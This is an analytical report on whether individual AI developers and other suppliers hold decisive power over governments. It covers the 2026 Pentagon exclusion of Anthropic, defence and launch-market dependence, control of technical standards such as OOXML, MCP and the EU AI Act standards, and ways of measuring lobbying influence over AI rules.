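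On 20 November, Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*). The court had not yet decided. Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026).

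If Anthropic wins, the Pentagon could still reject the company's terms and stop buying from it. Even Lin, who ruled for the company on most of its claims, wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier. The appeal will help decide how severely the government can punish a supplier for refusing the government's terms.

### The cost of excluding a supplier

Most of the government's leverage over Anthropic came from its power over the company's other customers. The Pentagon's own agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, averaging at most $100 million a year, or about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's $81 billion revenue run rate in November 2026. Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic was a much greater threat. The company estimated that the restrictions, if they stood, could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than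 a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns.

Lin struck down that order. The surviving designation covers Pentagon work. National Law Review notes that the D.C. Circuit was sceptical about the harm to Anthropic's reputation because the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, which is some evidence of dominance, but it did not get the contract terms it wanted.

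Nobody has published a figure for what replacing Claude cost the Pentagon, but the timetable gives some idea of the difficulty. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that US forces used Claude in strikes on Iran within hours of Trump's February order. Hegseth's announcement allowed up to six months for a transition, and a memorandum of 5 March gave the Pentagon 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. The removal was still unfinished in late September, according to the Associated Press report. The California injunction may have slowed it, so the delay may not be due only to technical difficulty.

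Contractors faced costs as well. Trade associations told the California court that the February orders had led to cancelled contracts, and that some members would have to re-engineer their products to keep Pentagon work. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. It was also unclear how widely the ban applied. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that by 19 October the Pentagon had still not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contractor database, which it must do before it can apply the exclusion broadly.

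The government also kept trying to use Anthropic's newest technology. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity skills, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. Seventeen former national-security officials later cited the Pentagon's interest in Mythos as an example of what could be lost by excluding Anthropic, according to MeriTalk. The officials support Anthropic's appeal, but their example is a good one, because the Pentagon could replace a general-purpose model more easily than one with unusual skills in a single field.

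The Pentagon's dependence on Claude was therefore real but limited. Replacing Claude took months and caused disruption, but the Pentagon judged this acceptable even during a war. It could keep using the installed version during the transition, which gave it much more time than it would have had if Claude had run only on Anthropic's own computers.

### Do the replacement contracts contain similar limits?

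The other developers' contracts are not fully public. OpenAI published parts of its agreement, which lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Under the agreement, the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. In early March, after public criticism, OpenAI added a clause against deliberately using the models for domestic surveillance of US persons. OpenAI also said it would run the models in the cloud and keep control of its safety software.

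The technology news site The Information reported in April that Google's agreement lets the government use its models for any lawful purpose. The agreement reportedly says that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and that Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. Anthropic had offered a very similar disclaimer.

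These terms cover the same subjects as Anthropic's but may be much weaker. If the Pentagon changed its policy to let some weapon operate without human control, OpenAI's published clause would allow that use unless a law or regulation forbade it. Anthropic's would still have prohibited it. Google's phrase "not intended for" may also be harder to enforce than a ban. However, OpenAI controls its safety software, which could give it a practical way to refuse requests. Anthropic did not have this because it handed over its models.

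Anthropic may have influenced these contracts even though it lost its own. Its refusal made the two uses a public issue, and OpenAI strengthened its surveillance clause within days. But OpenAI might have asked for some limits anyway, and nobody outside the negotiations has seen the earlier drafts. To tell whether Anthropic's refusal changed the terms, an investigator would need to compare drafts from before and after 27 February.

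The episode is strong evidence that Anthropic had no effective veto over the Pentagon's terms in 2026, but weaker evidence that developers as a group had none. Each developer's bargaining power depended on what its rivals would accept. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all refused the same two uses, the Pentagon would have had to give way, compel one of them or rely on less capable models. The case also concerned contract terms. A company that cannot set those may still be able to block a bill in Congress, where the government gains nothing from being able to change suppliers.

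### From 51 prime contractors to 5

Other military suppliers have been much harder to replace. According to the Pentagon's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, which contract directly with the government and manage the subcontractors, fell from 51 in the 1990s to 5. The remaining five are Lockheed Martin, RTX (formerly Raytheon), General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. The number of tactical missile suppliers fell from 13 to 3, and the number of fixed-wing aircraft makers fell from 8 to 3.

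For several years in the 1990s, the US government encouraged defence companies to merge. At a dinner in 1993, later nicknamed the Last Supper, deputy defence secretary William Perry told industry executives that budgets were shrinking and that the Pentagon expected many of their companies to disappear. But in 1998 the Justice Department sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman, and the companies abandoned the deal.

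William Hartung and Stephen Semler calculated in *Profits of War* (2025) that the five largest Pentagon contractors received $771 billion of the $2.4 trillion in contracts awarded from 2020 to 2024, or about 32 percent. Lockheed Martin, the largest, received about 13 percent of the total. A concentration index based on these totals would be very low, but the Pentagon can buy the F-35 fighter only from Lockheed Martin. Dependence on a military supplier is easier to see for a single weapon than in the whole budget, and dependence on an AI developer may likewise be easier to see for a particular military task.

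The F-35 also shows how dependence can outlast the purchase. The Pentagon did not obtain all the technical data it needs to maintain the aircraft, so it relies heavily on Lockheed Martin and other contractors for repairs. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, called this "acquisition malpractice" in 2023. An agency would be in a similar position if it let an AI developer build its agents and keep the instructions, test results and records of past work that a new supplier would need.

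A company that controls a component can also drive out competitors. In 2018 Northrop Grumman bought Orbital ATK, one of two large US makers of solid rocket motors. A year later Boeing withdrew from the competition to build the next intercontinental missile, complaining that the purchase gave Northrop Grumman an unfair advantage. Northrop Grumman won the $13.3 billion development contract in 2020 as the only bidder. By 2024 the estimated cost of the whole programme had risen by 81 percent, but the Pentagon continued it because it saw no acceptable alternative.

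These suppliers may also have a collective veto over some rules. In 2025 the House and Senate versions of the annual defence bill both contained measures to help the military repair its own equipment. Contractors' trade associations opposed them, and the final text left them out. Because both chambers had recorded support for the measures, their removal is better evidence of a veto than most failed bills are. But the opposition came from an industry, so this is not evidence that any one company was decisive.

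### Paying for a second supplier

In the 1970s, Pratt & Whitney was the only engine supplier for the Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters. The Air Force was unhappy with the engine's reliability and the company's response, so it paid General Electric to develop an alternative. In 1984 it gave General Electric 75 percent of the next year's engine order and Pratt & Whitney the rest. The threat of competition had already led Pratt & Whitney to offer better terms, so a second supplier can be useful before it delivers anything.

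A second supplier can also seem too expensive. The Pentagon spent about $3 billion developing another engine for the F-35 and cancelled it in 2011, when finishing it would have cost almost as much again. Pratt & Whitney remains the only supplier of the plane's engines. A second supplier is cheaper for AI because several companies have already developed competing models for commercial customers. The Pentagon mainly has to pay for security approval, testing and training, and give the backup enough regular work to keep it usable.

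### SpaceX and Starlink

SpaceX began its military launch business as a second supplier. From 2006 the Air Force bought almost all its large launches from United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. SpaceX sued in 2014 over a sole-source order for dozens of rockets, settled in early 2015 and won approval to compete that May. A decade later it had the largest share. In April 2025 the Space Force divided 54 of its most demanding future launches among three companies:

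| Company | Launches | Share of launches | Expected value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 28 | 52% | $5.9 billion | 43% |
| ULA | 19 | 35% | $5.4 billion | 39% |
| Blue Origin | 7 | 13% | $2.4 billion | 17% |

The average launch costs about $212 million from SpaceX, $282 million from ULA and $341 million from Blue Origin. If SpaceX had flown all 54 launches at its average price, the total would have been about $2.3 billion lower. This is only a rough estimate of what the Space Force pays to have alternatives, because the missions differ and SpaceX might charge more without rivals.

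The alternatives to SpaceX are also less ready than the table suggests. Blue Origin's large rocket, New Glenn, had flown only once when the company received its share. The Space Force has moved several navigation satellites to SpaceX because of delays to ULA's new Vulcan rocket. The award gave SpaceX about half of the launches, but the Space Force would probably struggle to replace the company for several years.

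This dependence became public in June 2025, during an argument between Trump and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk. Trump suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk responded that SpaceX would retire Dragon, then the only US spacecraft regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that they could not cancel most of them without harming the Pentagon or NASA. NASA had paid for a second crew spacecraft, Boeing's Starliner, but its first crewed flight had gone so badly that the astronauts came home on a Dragon.

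Neither side carried out its threat, so the episode is weak evidence of what SpaceX could demand. But officials who considered expelling SpaceX reportedly found too few substitutes, whereas eight months later the Pentagon was willing to expel Anthropic, which had several rivals.

Since Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine has depended heavily on SpaceX's satellite-internet service, Starlink, which its army uses to communicate and control drones. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has acknowledged refusing a Ukrainian request to activate Starlink near Russian-occupied Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. Reuters reported in July 2025 that he had also ordered coverage shut off in parts of southern Ukraine during a counter-offensive in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The refusal over Crimea alone shows that a supplier can limit a military operation when the customer has no substitute.

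Governments responded by paying for the service themselves and looking for alternatives. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, and Poland pays for many of the terminals. Germany funded access to OneWeb, a satellite network owned by the French company Eutelsat. In April 2025 Ukraine had more than 50,000 Starlink terminals but fewer than 1,000 OneWeb terminals. Three months later, a worldwide Starlink failure interrupted communications along the front for about two and a half hours.

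Starlink users depend continuously on SpaceX's satellites, and SpaceX can switch off service in an area without touching the customer's equipment. Anthropic could not cut off the Pentagon this way, because it had delivered its models to systems it did not control. A military that uses AI through a developer's own cloud is closer to the position of Ukraine's military, which relies on Starlink.

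## Records of who writes technical standards

The Pentagon could reject Anthropic's contract terms and buy from other developers. A company's influence over a technical standard is harder to escape, because its rivals may have to follow the same standard. A technical standard is a published specification of how a product should work, or how its maker should test or manage it. Most standards are voluntary, but some have legal effects. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves much of the detail to standards that company employees help to write.

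### From proposal to adoption

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write computing standards through a joint committee. Its members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in the United Kingdom, and each country has one vote. Some countries are participating members, which must vote, and others are observers.

A standard usually begins as a proposal. If two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it, and a few of them offer experts, a working group writes a draft. An editor maintains the text, and a convenor runs the meetings and judges when the experts agree. National bodies then comment and vote. Excluding abstentions, the draft passes if at least two-thirds of participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

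A firm can steer this process at several points. If it submits the first draft, the others edit its text. If it employs the editor, it has a say in the wording. If it has offices in many countries, it can also join several of the "mirror committees" that decide how each country votes.

One firm might be able to stop a standard in a working group, although stopping it by ballot takes many countries. ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests". They don't require unanimity, but a convenor who considers one large firm an important part could hold back a draft until that firm is satisfied.

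Europe has its own standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which also have national members. A standard they write at the European Commission's request to support a law is called a harmonised standard. The Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's *Official Journal*. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A harmonised standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, so the Commission has a veto over that effect.

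In an industry consortium, companies join directly and often cast their own votes, so each company's power to block a decision (Coleman's "power to prevent action") can be calculated from the voting rules. A de facto standard emerges without a vote, when one firm's format becomes so common that others copy it. That firm can change the format whenever it likes, but others don't have to adopt the change.

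### What researchers can count

| Measure | Available data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chair and editor posts | Committee websites and some published drafts | A post offers influence, but its holder may not use it or may lose the argument |
| Share of accepted contributions | Good for mobile-phone and internet standards, whose groups publish proposals; mostly confidential at ISO and CEN-CENELEC | A corrected typing error can count as much as a new design |
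| Ballots decided by affiliated members | National votes are often known, but votes inside mirror committees rarely are | Consultants and business partners may not reveal whom they represent |
| Standard-essential patents | Public databases of patents that their owners declare essential | Owners declare too many |
| Rivals' adoption of a firm's own protocol | Product documentation, downloads and public code | Rivals can use a protocol without its author controlling it |

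An analyst can test a firm's influence on a ballot by removing the votes of everyone affiliated with it and seeing whether the result changes. Judging influence from contributions requires records of rejected proposals as well as accepted ones. A company that gets 100 of 500 proposals accepted may have less influence than one that gets 18 of 20 accepted, even though its share of the accepted text is larger.

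A patent is standard-essential if making a product that meets the standard requires using the patented invention. Owners often declare a patent essential before the standard is finished, and the declarations in the databases are generally not checked for accuracy. In a 2005 study, David Goodman and Robert Myers had engineers examine 732 families of patents declared essential to third-generation mobile phones, and only 157 (21 percent) appeared to be essential.

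### Microsoft's document format at ISO

Microsoft's attempt to make its Office file format an international standard is a well-documented test of these measures. Some governments had begun to prefer open formats, and in 2006 ISO approved a rival one, OpenDocument, that IBM and Sun Microsystems supported. Microsoft took its format, Office Open XML (OOXML), to the consortium Ecma International, which approved it that December by 20 votes to 1, with IBM opposed. Ecma then sent the specification, more than 6,000 pages long, to ISO and IEC on a fast track that skipped the usual drafting stages.

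| Ballot | Participating members in favour (at least 66.7% needed) | All votes against (at most 25% allowed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | 17 of 32 (53%) | 18 of 69 (26%) | Failed |
| March 2008 | 24 of 32 (75%) | 10 of 71 (14%) | Passed |

The number of participating members rose from 30 to 41 before the first ballot. Critics accused Microsoft of encouraging countries with little record of work on the committee to join and vote yes, and most of the newcomers supported the format. In Sweden, more than twenty companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee shortly before its vote. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support if they joined and voted yes. Microsoft called the offer a mistake and said it had corrected it. Sweden's standards body cancelled the vote because one company had voted more than once.

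The newcomers may have decided the final ballot. OOXML won 24 of 32 votes and needed two-thirds, so it would have failed if at least nine of the yes votes had been missing. But discounting every newcomer's yes vote assumes that they were all there because of Microsoft, which nobody has shown. The format had also changed after countries submitted thousands of comments, and several that had voted no, including the United Kingdom and Japan, switched to yes. Microsoft accused IBM of organising the opposition. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval, but ISO and IEC rejected their appeals.

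Microsoft had considerable power to get a standard approved, but it needed a second attempt and a revised text. Its opponents needed only 11 of the 32 participating votes to stop OOXML, and in September they had 15. A company would need to win over about half as many countries to block an ISO standard as to pass one.

### Rambus and the memory-chip patents

A company with few votes can still gain power over a standard through patents. Rambus, which designs memory technology, belonged to the memory-chip consortium JEDEC from 1992 to 1996. It did not tell the other members that it was seeking patents on technology they were discussing, and it amended its applications to cover that technology. Once manufacturers had invested heavily in JEDEC's standards, Rambus demanded royalties and sued companies that refused to pay.

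In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission found that Rambus had illegally gained a monopoly, and it later capped the company's royalties. The D.C. Circuit threw out the decision in 2008 because the agency had not shown that JEDEC would have chosen different technology if Rambus had disclosed its patents. JEDEC might have chosen the same technology and negotiated a lower price, and the court held that losing that chance was not in itself harm to competition. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2009. Later that year Rambus settled with the European Commission, agreeing for five years to charge nothing for the two oldest standards and at most 1.5 percent for later ones. The European Commission did not find that Rambus had broken the law.

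The D.C. Circuit's question resembles the test for an effective veto, because both depend on what would have happened without the company's conduct. Counts of editors, contributions or votes would not have helped anyone predict Rambus's later power, because the company left JEDEC years before the consortium finished one of the main standards.

### Who writes Europe's AI standards

CEN and CENELEC assigned the AI Act standards to a joint committee, JTC 21, whose membership they don't publish. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report from Corporate Europe Observatory, used LinkedIn and other websites to identify 143 people involved in the committee. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent of the total. Another 23 worked for universities or think tanks and 13 for civil society. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, concluded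 that industry dominates the committee.

In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission accepted that industry was still the majority and called this normal for highly technical work. It also said the committee had more than 200 registered experts. If the total was exactly 200 and included everyone the researchers found, the share working for companies and consultancies would be between 39 percent, if the 57 experts they did not find all worked elsewhere, and 68 percent, if all 57 worked for companies or consultancies.

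A year later the European Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This differs from the earlier count, but the committee's composition may not have changed. If the 24 consultants in the earlier count had described themselves as independent, the corporate share would have been only 38 percent. A consultant working for an AI developer could appear in the statistics as an independent expert, and outsiders could not easily check, because the committee's online platform records which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

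Neither count suggests that a single frontier developer dominates the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory identified four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. Microsoft's four were about 3 percent of the people it identified. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the companies named, perhaps because the AI Act deals with general-purpose models mainly through a separate code of practice.

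Headcounts can understate a company's influence. An official on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. One expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. This account is anonymous, and a delegation leader must present the position the national committee has agreed. But it illustrates why an investigator should count employers as well as countries.

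Other groups also hold important posts, but their resources are limited. According to the Commission, a small-business association convenes the working group on risk and quality management standards, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The Commission gives the trade unions an average of €366,000 a year for all their standards work, not just AI.

### A dispute over one standard

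The strongest evidence about companies' influence comes from a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An expert who worked on both the international committee and its European counterpart, JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it as the AI Act's standard for quality management. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also JTC 21's editor for this item.

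The push failed. JTC 21's experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's processes, whereas the AI Act regulates products. The Commission also found it unsuitable, partly because it addresses risks to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The committee agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary, and eventually produced a separate standard, EN 18286:2026. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that this was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act cited in the *Official Journal*. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

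Holding the editor's post therefore did not enable Microsoft to get the international standard adopted instead of a European one, but the company may still have influenced the text. Checking this would require comparing each company's proposals with successive drafts, and CEN-CENELEC's rules allow only participating organisations to see working documents. In their reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the two bodies pointed out that anyone can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry, and said they had published more about this committee than is customary, including a website and a newsletter. These measures help people who want to influence the final text, but they don't show who influenced earlier drafts.

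In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that access to minutes, agendas and lists of participants was still unresolved. The Commission had argued that drafts are not part of EU law and that publishing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

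Delaying a standard can matter as much as shaping its wording. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 held up work on quality management for more than a year, and some people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that large companies wanted such delays. The EU later postponed the start of the AI Act's high-risk rules from August 2026, partly to leave time for standards. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the new dates as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for safety components in products.

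A company that could delay a standard might therefore be able to delay the law it supports. But there is no evidence that one company caused this delay. The committee was trying to turn fundamental rights into technical requirements, which no earlier harmonised standard had done, and the Commission found problems in many of its drafts. If a committee is blocked, the AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications". In early 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

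### Anthropic's Model Context Protocol

Anthropic had much more control over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which it wrote and released in November 2024. The protocol is a standard way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. Without a shared protocol, programmers might have to build 50 separate connections for five chatbots to use ten databases. A shared protocol reduces this to 15 pieces of software, one for each chatbot and database.

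OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google and Microsoft soon followed. For the end of that year, Anthropic reported more than 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with MCP, and 10,000 active servers, according to arthurdenture's summary in *Anthropic Donates Model Context Protocol to Agentic AI Foundation Under Linux Foundation*. Automated systems download the same software repeatedly, so there are certainly far fewer users than downloads. Adoption by OpenAI, Google and Microsoft is better evidence of success, because they could have promoted a protocol of their own.

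Wide adoption of Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) may make Anthropic easier to leave. A company that connects its customer records to Claude through MCP can reuse much of that work with ChatGPT. Rivals gain access to thousands of tools without persuading each tool's maker to support them. Adoption would give Anthropic power over these rivals only if Anthropic could also control how the protocol changes, who may use it or who may claim to support it.

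In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. The other two founding projects were AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving instructions to coding agents, and goose, an agent made by the payments company Block (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The Stack reports that eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, each paid $350,000 for "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects". The foundation later announced 97 more members and a new board chair, David Nalley of Amazon Web Services.

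These numbers are weak evidence of who controls MCP itself. The Model Context Protocol (2025) blog explains that the foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while each project keeps full control of its technical direction. The maintainers, who approve changes to the protocol, stayed in charge after the donation. Anthropic also said that the governance model would not change.

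At the time of the transfer, that model gave the final say to two lead maintainers, who had created MCP at Anthropic and could veto any decision by the others. In Coleman's terms, each had full power to prevent action within the project. The other maintainers included employees of rival companies. The rules gave positions to individuals and reserved no seats for their employers, so a lead maintainer who moved to Google could keep the veto.

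MCP's open licence also lets anyone who dislikes a veto copy the protocol and develop it separately, which programmers call forking. A fork by a small company would probably fail because few tools would support it. One that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all backed might quickly replace the original, so Anthropic's control depends partly on keeping its largest competitors satisfied.

MCP is easier to study than JTC 21 because it has a public record of proposals. An investigator could list every proposed change, its author's employer, who objected and what the maintainers decided. If the lead maintainers regularly approved changes that helped Claude over objections from other companies, and those companies adopted the changes anyway, Anthropic would have real control. In November 2025, maintainers at OpenAI and Anthropic jointly proposed an important extension that lets tools display interactive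 pages inside a chatbot, building on work by outside programmers. This is evidence against such control, but one friendly collaboration doesn't establish who would win a dispute.

Trademarks can give a specification's author control even when the specification is free. Sun Microsystems published the specification for its Java programming platform, but anyone who wanted to call a product Java-compatible had to pass Sun's tests. Sun refused to license the tests to the Apache Software Foundation on terms that suited Apache's open-source version. The Linux Foundation normally holds the trademarks of the projects it hosts, which makes it harder for a founding company to use them this way. An investigator checking MCP for a similar problem would ask who owns the name, who runs any compatibility tests, and whether either has turned away a competitor.

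Patents are another possible route. Open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 let people use any of a contributor's patents that the contribution needs, which limits what MCP's authors can later demand. They do not bind companies that contributed nothing, so such a company could still ask MCP's users for royalties on its patents.

### OpenAI's API format

OpenAI's API format became a standard without a foundation or a vote. The format determines how a program's request to a model labels the user's message, earlier messages, settings and available tools. OpenAI introduced the format, called Chat Completions, in March 2023. Many programmers soon wrote software for it, so other suppliers, including DeepSeek, Google and xAI, made their services accept requests in the same form. A customer changing supplier may therefore need to replace only the model's name, the web address and the access key.

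This copying is evidence of OpenAI's early lead, but it also makes it easier for customers to leave OpenAI. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI compete with Anthropic in the same way, by accepting requests in its format, which lets customers run Claude Code with a cheaper model. Some difficulties remain, because models respond differently to the same instructions and some features have no equivalent elsewhere.

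One measure of OpenAI's control is how other suppliers respond when it changes the format. In March 2025 it introduced a replacement, the Responses API, designed for agents. If OpenAI controlled the standard, other suppliers would have had to switch quickly or lose customers. Many kept offering the older format, and OpenAI itself promised to support Chat Completions indefinitely. Existing software written for the older format constrained OpenAI as well as its rivals. In January 2026 OpenAI backed Open Responses, an open specification based on the newer format, which suggests that it wanted other suppliers to adopt the format but could not force them to.

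OpenAI would probably also struggle to stop the copying in court. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that Google's copying of about 11,500 lines of Java's interface code for Android was fair use. The justices did not decide whether copyright covers such interfaces, and another case could turn out differently. But a supplier that copies only the format of OpenAI's requests and writes its own software to answer them copies much less than Google did.

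## Lobbying records and the fate of AI laws

Other suppliers could copy OpenAI's format without permission, but a law needs the approval of legislators and usually of a governor or president. Companies try to persuade these people, and only part of that effort becomes public. In the United States, companies that lobby Congress must report how much they spend and which bills they discuss, but not whether they support or oppose them. Researchers have to find out separately what each company wanted and whether its lobbying made a difference.

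### Three ways to measure influence

Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, compares three methods that political scientists use. The first, preference attainment, compares what an organisation asked for with what the final rule says. In one version, a researcher places every position on a scale and calculates how much closer the decision moved to what the organisation wanted:

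gain = |wanted − first draft| − |wanted − final rule|

Suppose the scale measures strictness from 0 to 10, the first draft is at 7 and the final rule is at 5.

| Organisation | Wanted | Distance from first draft | Distance from final rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 2 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Firm B | 5 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Campaign group | 10 | 3 | 5 | −2 |

Firm A and Firm B gain the same amount, even if only Firm A lobbied. The campaign group appears to have failed, but without its efforts the final rule might have been at 3.

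Another version, called paired comparisons, gives an organisation a point for each rival whose position was further from the final rule. Firm B would come first with two points, simply because it wanted a moderate rule. Dür suspects that this bias explains why a study of the 1992 climate convention credited the United States with much less influence than the European Union or Japan.

The second method, attributed influence, is to ask lobbyists, officials or outside experts who was influential. Their answers can cover private conversations that left no record, but they measure reputation, and respondents may answer strategically. In surveys about European trade policy, campaign groups complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the power of campaign groups.

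In the third method, process tracing, a researcher follows a decision step by step through documents and interviews, looking for evidence that lobbying changed officials' minds. This is the best way to compare rival explanations, but it is slow, and if nobody mentions a private meeting, the researcher may wrongly conclude that lobbying had no influence. Dür concludes that process tracing tends to understate influence and preference attainment tends to overstate it, so he recommends combining methods.

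### Tracing one clause

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a good test because the drafts are public and some of the lobbying papers have leaked. Independent experts led the drafting. The code is voluntary and gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act.

The second draft of the code, from December 2024, listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models would have to assess. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for this assessment to be optional, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl. The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of other risks for "potential consideration". The final code, published in July, does not include it among the four risks that every signatory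 must assess.

Preference attainment would count this as a full success for both companies, but other explanations also fit. Neither company acted alone, so the drafters might have made the same change if only one of them had asked. The drafters may also have had a legal reason, since the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, and much smaller systems can discriminate too. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, made the related argument that the code should cover only risks that developers can effectively reduce in the model itself.

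Political pressure is another possible cause of the change made in March. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported at the end of April that the US government had sent the European Commission a letter opposing the code. Corporate Europe Observatory dates the letter to April, so it probably came too late to explain the change. Vice-President JD Vance's attack on European AI regulation at the Paris summit in February was early enough that it could have contributed.

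Process tracing adds some evidence for the companies' influence. The drafting team invited model developers to dedicated workshops. Around 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, never received the minutes. In the larger meetings, participants had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. The companies clearly had better access, but the evidence does not include a note or an interview in which a drafter explains why discrimination moved to the other list.

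Opinions conflict about who had influence, in the way Dür describes. Google privately complained that other participants heavily outweighed model developers, while a civil society source said that campaign groups felt "drowned out". Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and technical to follow. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accuses the Commission of again giving a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the process.

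The companies did not get everything they wanted. The unsigned paper called mandatory third-party risk assessments a mistake, but the final code still requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions. Google wrote in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version was closer to Europe's economic goals than the first, but that it still feared the code would slow AI development in Europe. The evidence supports the view that large developers as a group weakened the code, but it doesn't show that any one of them could have done so alone.

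### Studies of influence on AI policy

Few researchers have studied influence over AI policy one company at a time. Most study regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as industry influence that leads to a policy against the public interest. By this definition, a developer could have an effective veto without capture if the rule it blocked would have harmed the public interest. Capture can also occur when no single firm has a veto.

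Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people who worked on AI policy in government, universities, think tanks and campaign groups. None of these people worked for a company developing general-purpose models at the time. The interviewer showed them a table of ways companies might exert influence and asked which mattered most.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
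|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Companies' status with officials | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, but most also thought that US policy had not yet been captured. The counts show what these experts noticed, with some prompting from the table, rather than how often each channel worked. The interviews also took place before nearly all the legislative fights that could now serve as tests.

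*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and reports 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common categories were shaping public debate and evading or stretching the law. The number of instances depends on what journalists choose to cover, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture.

Public comments give researchers more to compare. US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests related to AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence overall than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society cited more research and legal sources. This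 weakens the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, at least through public comments. Companies may be using private meetings instead, which the study could not observe.

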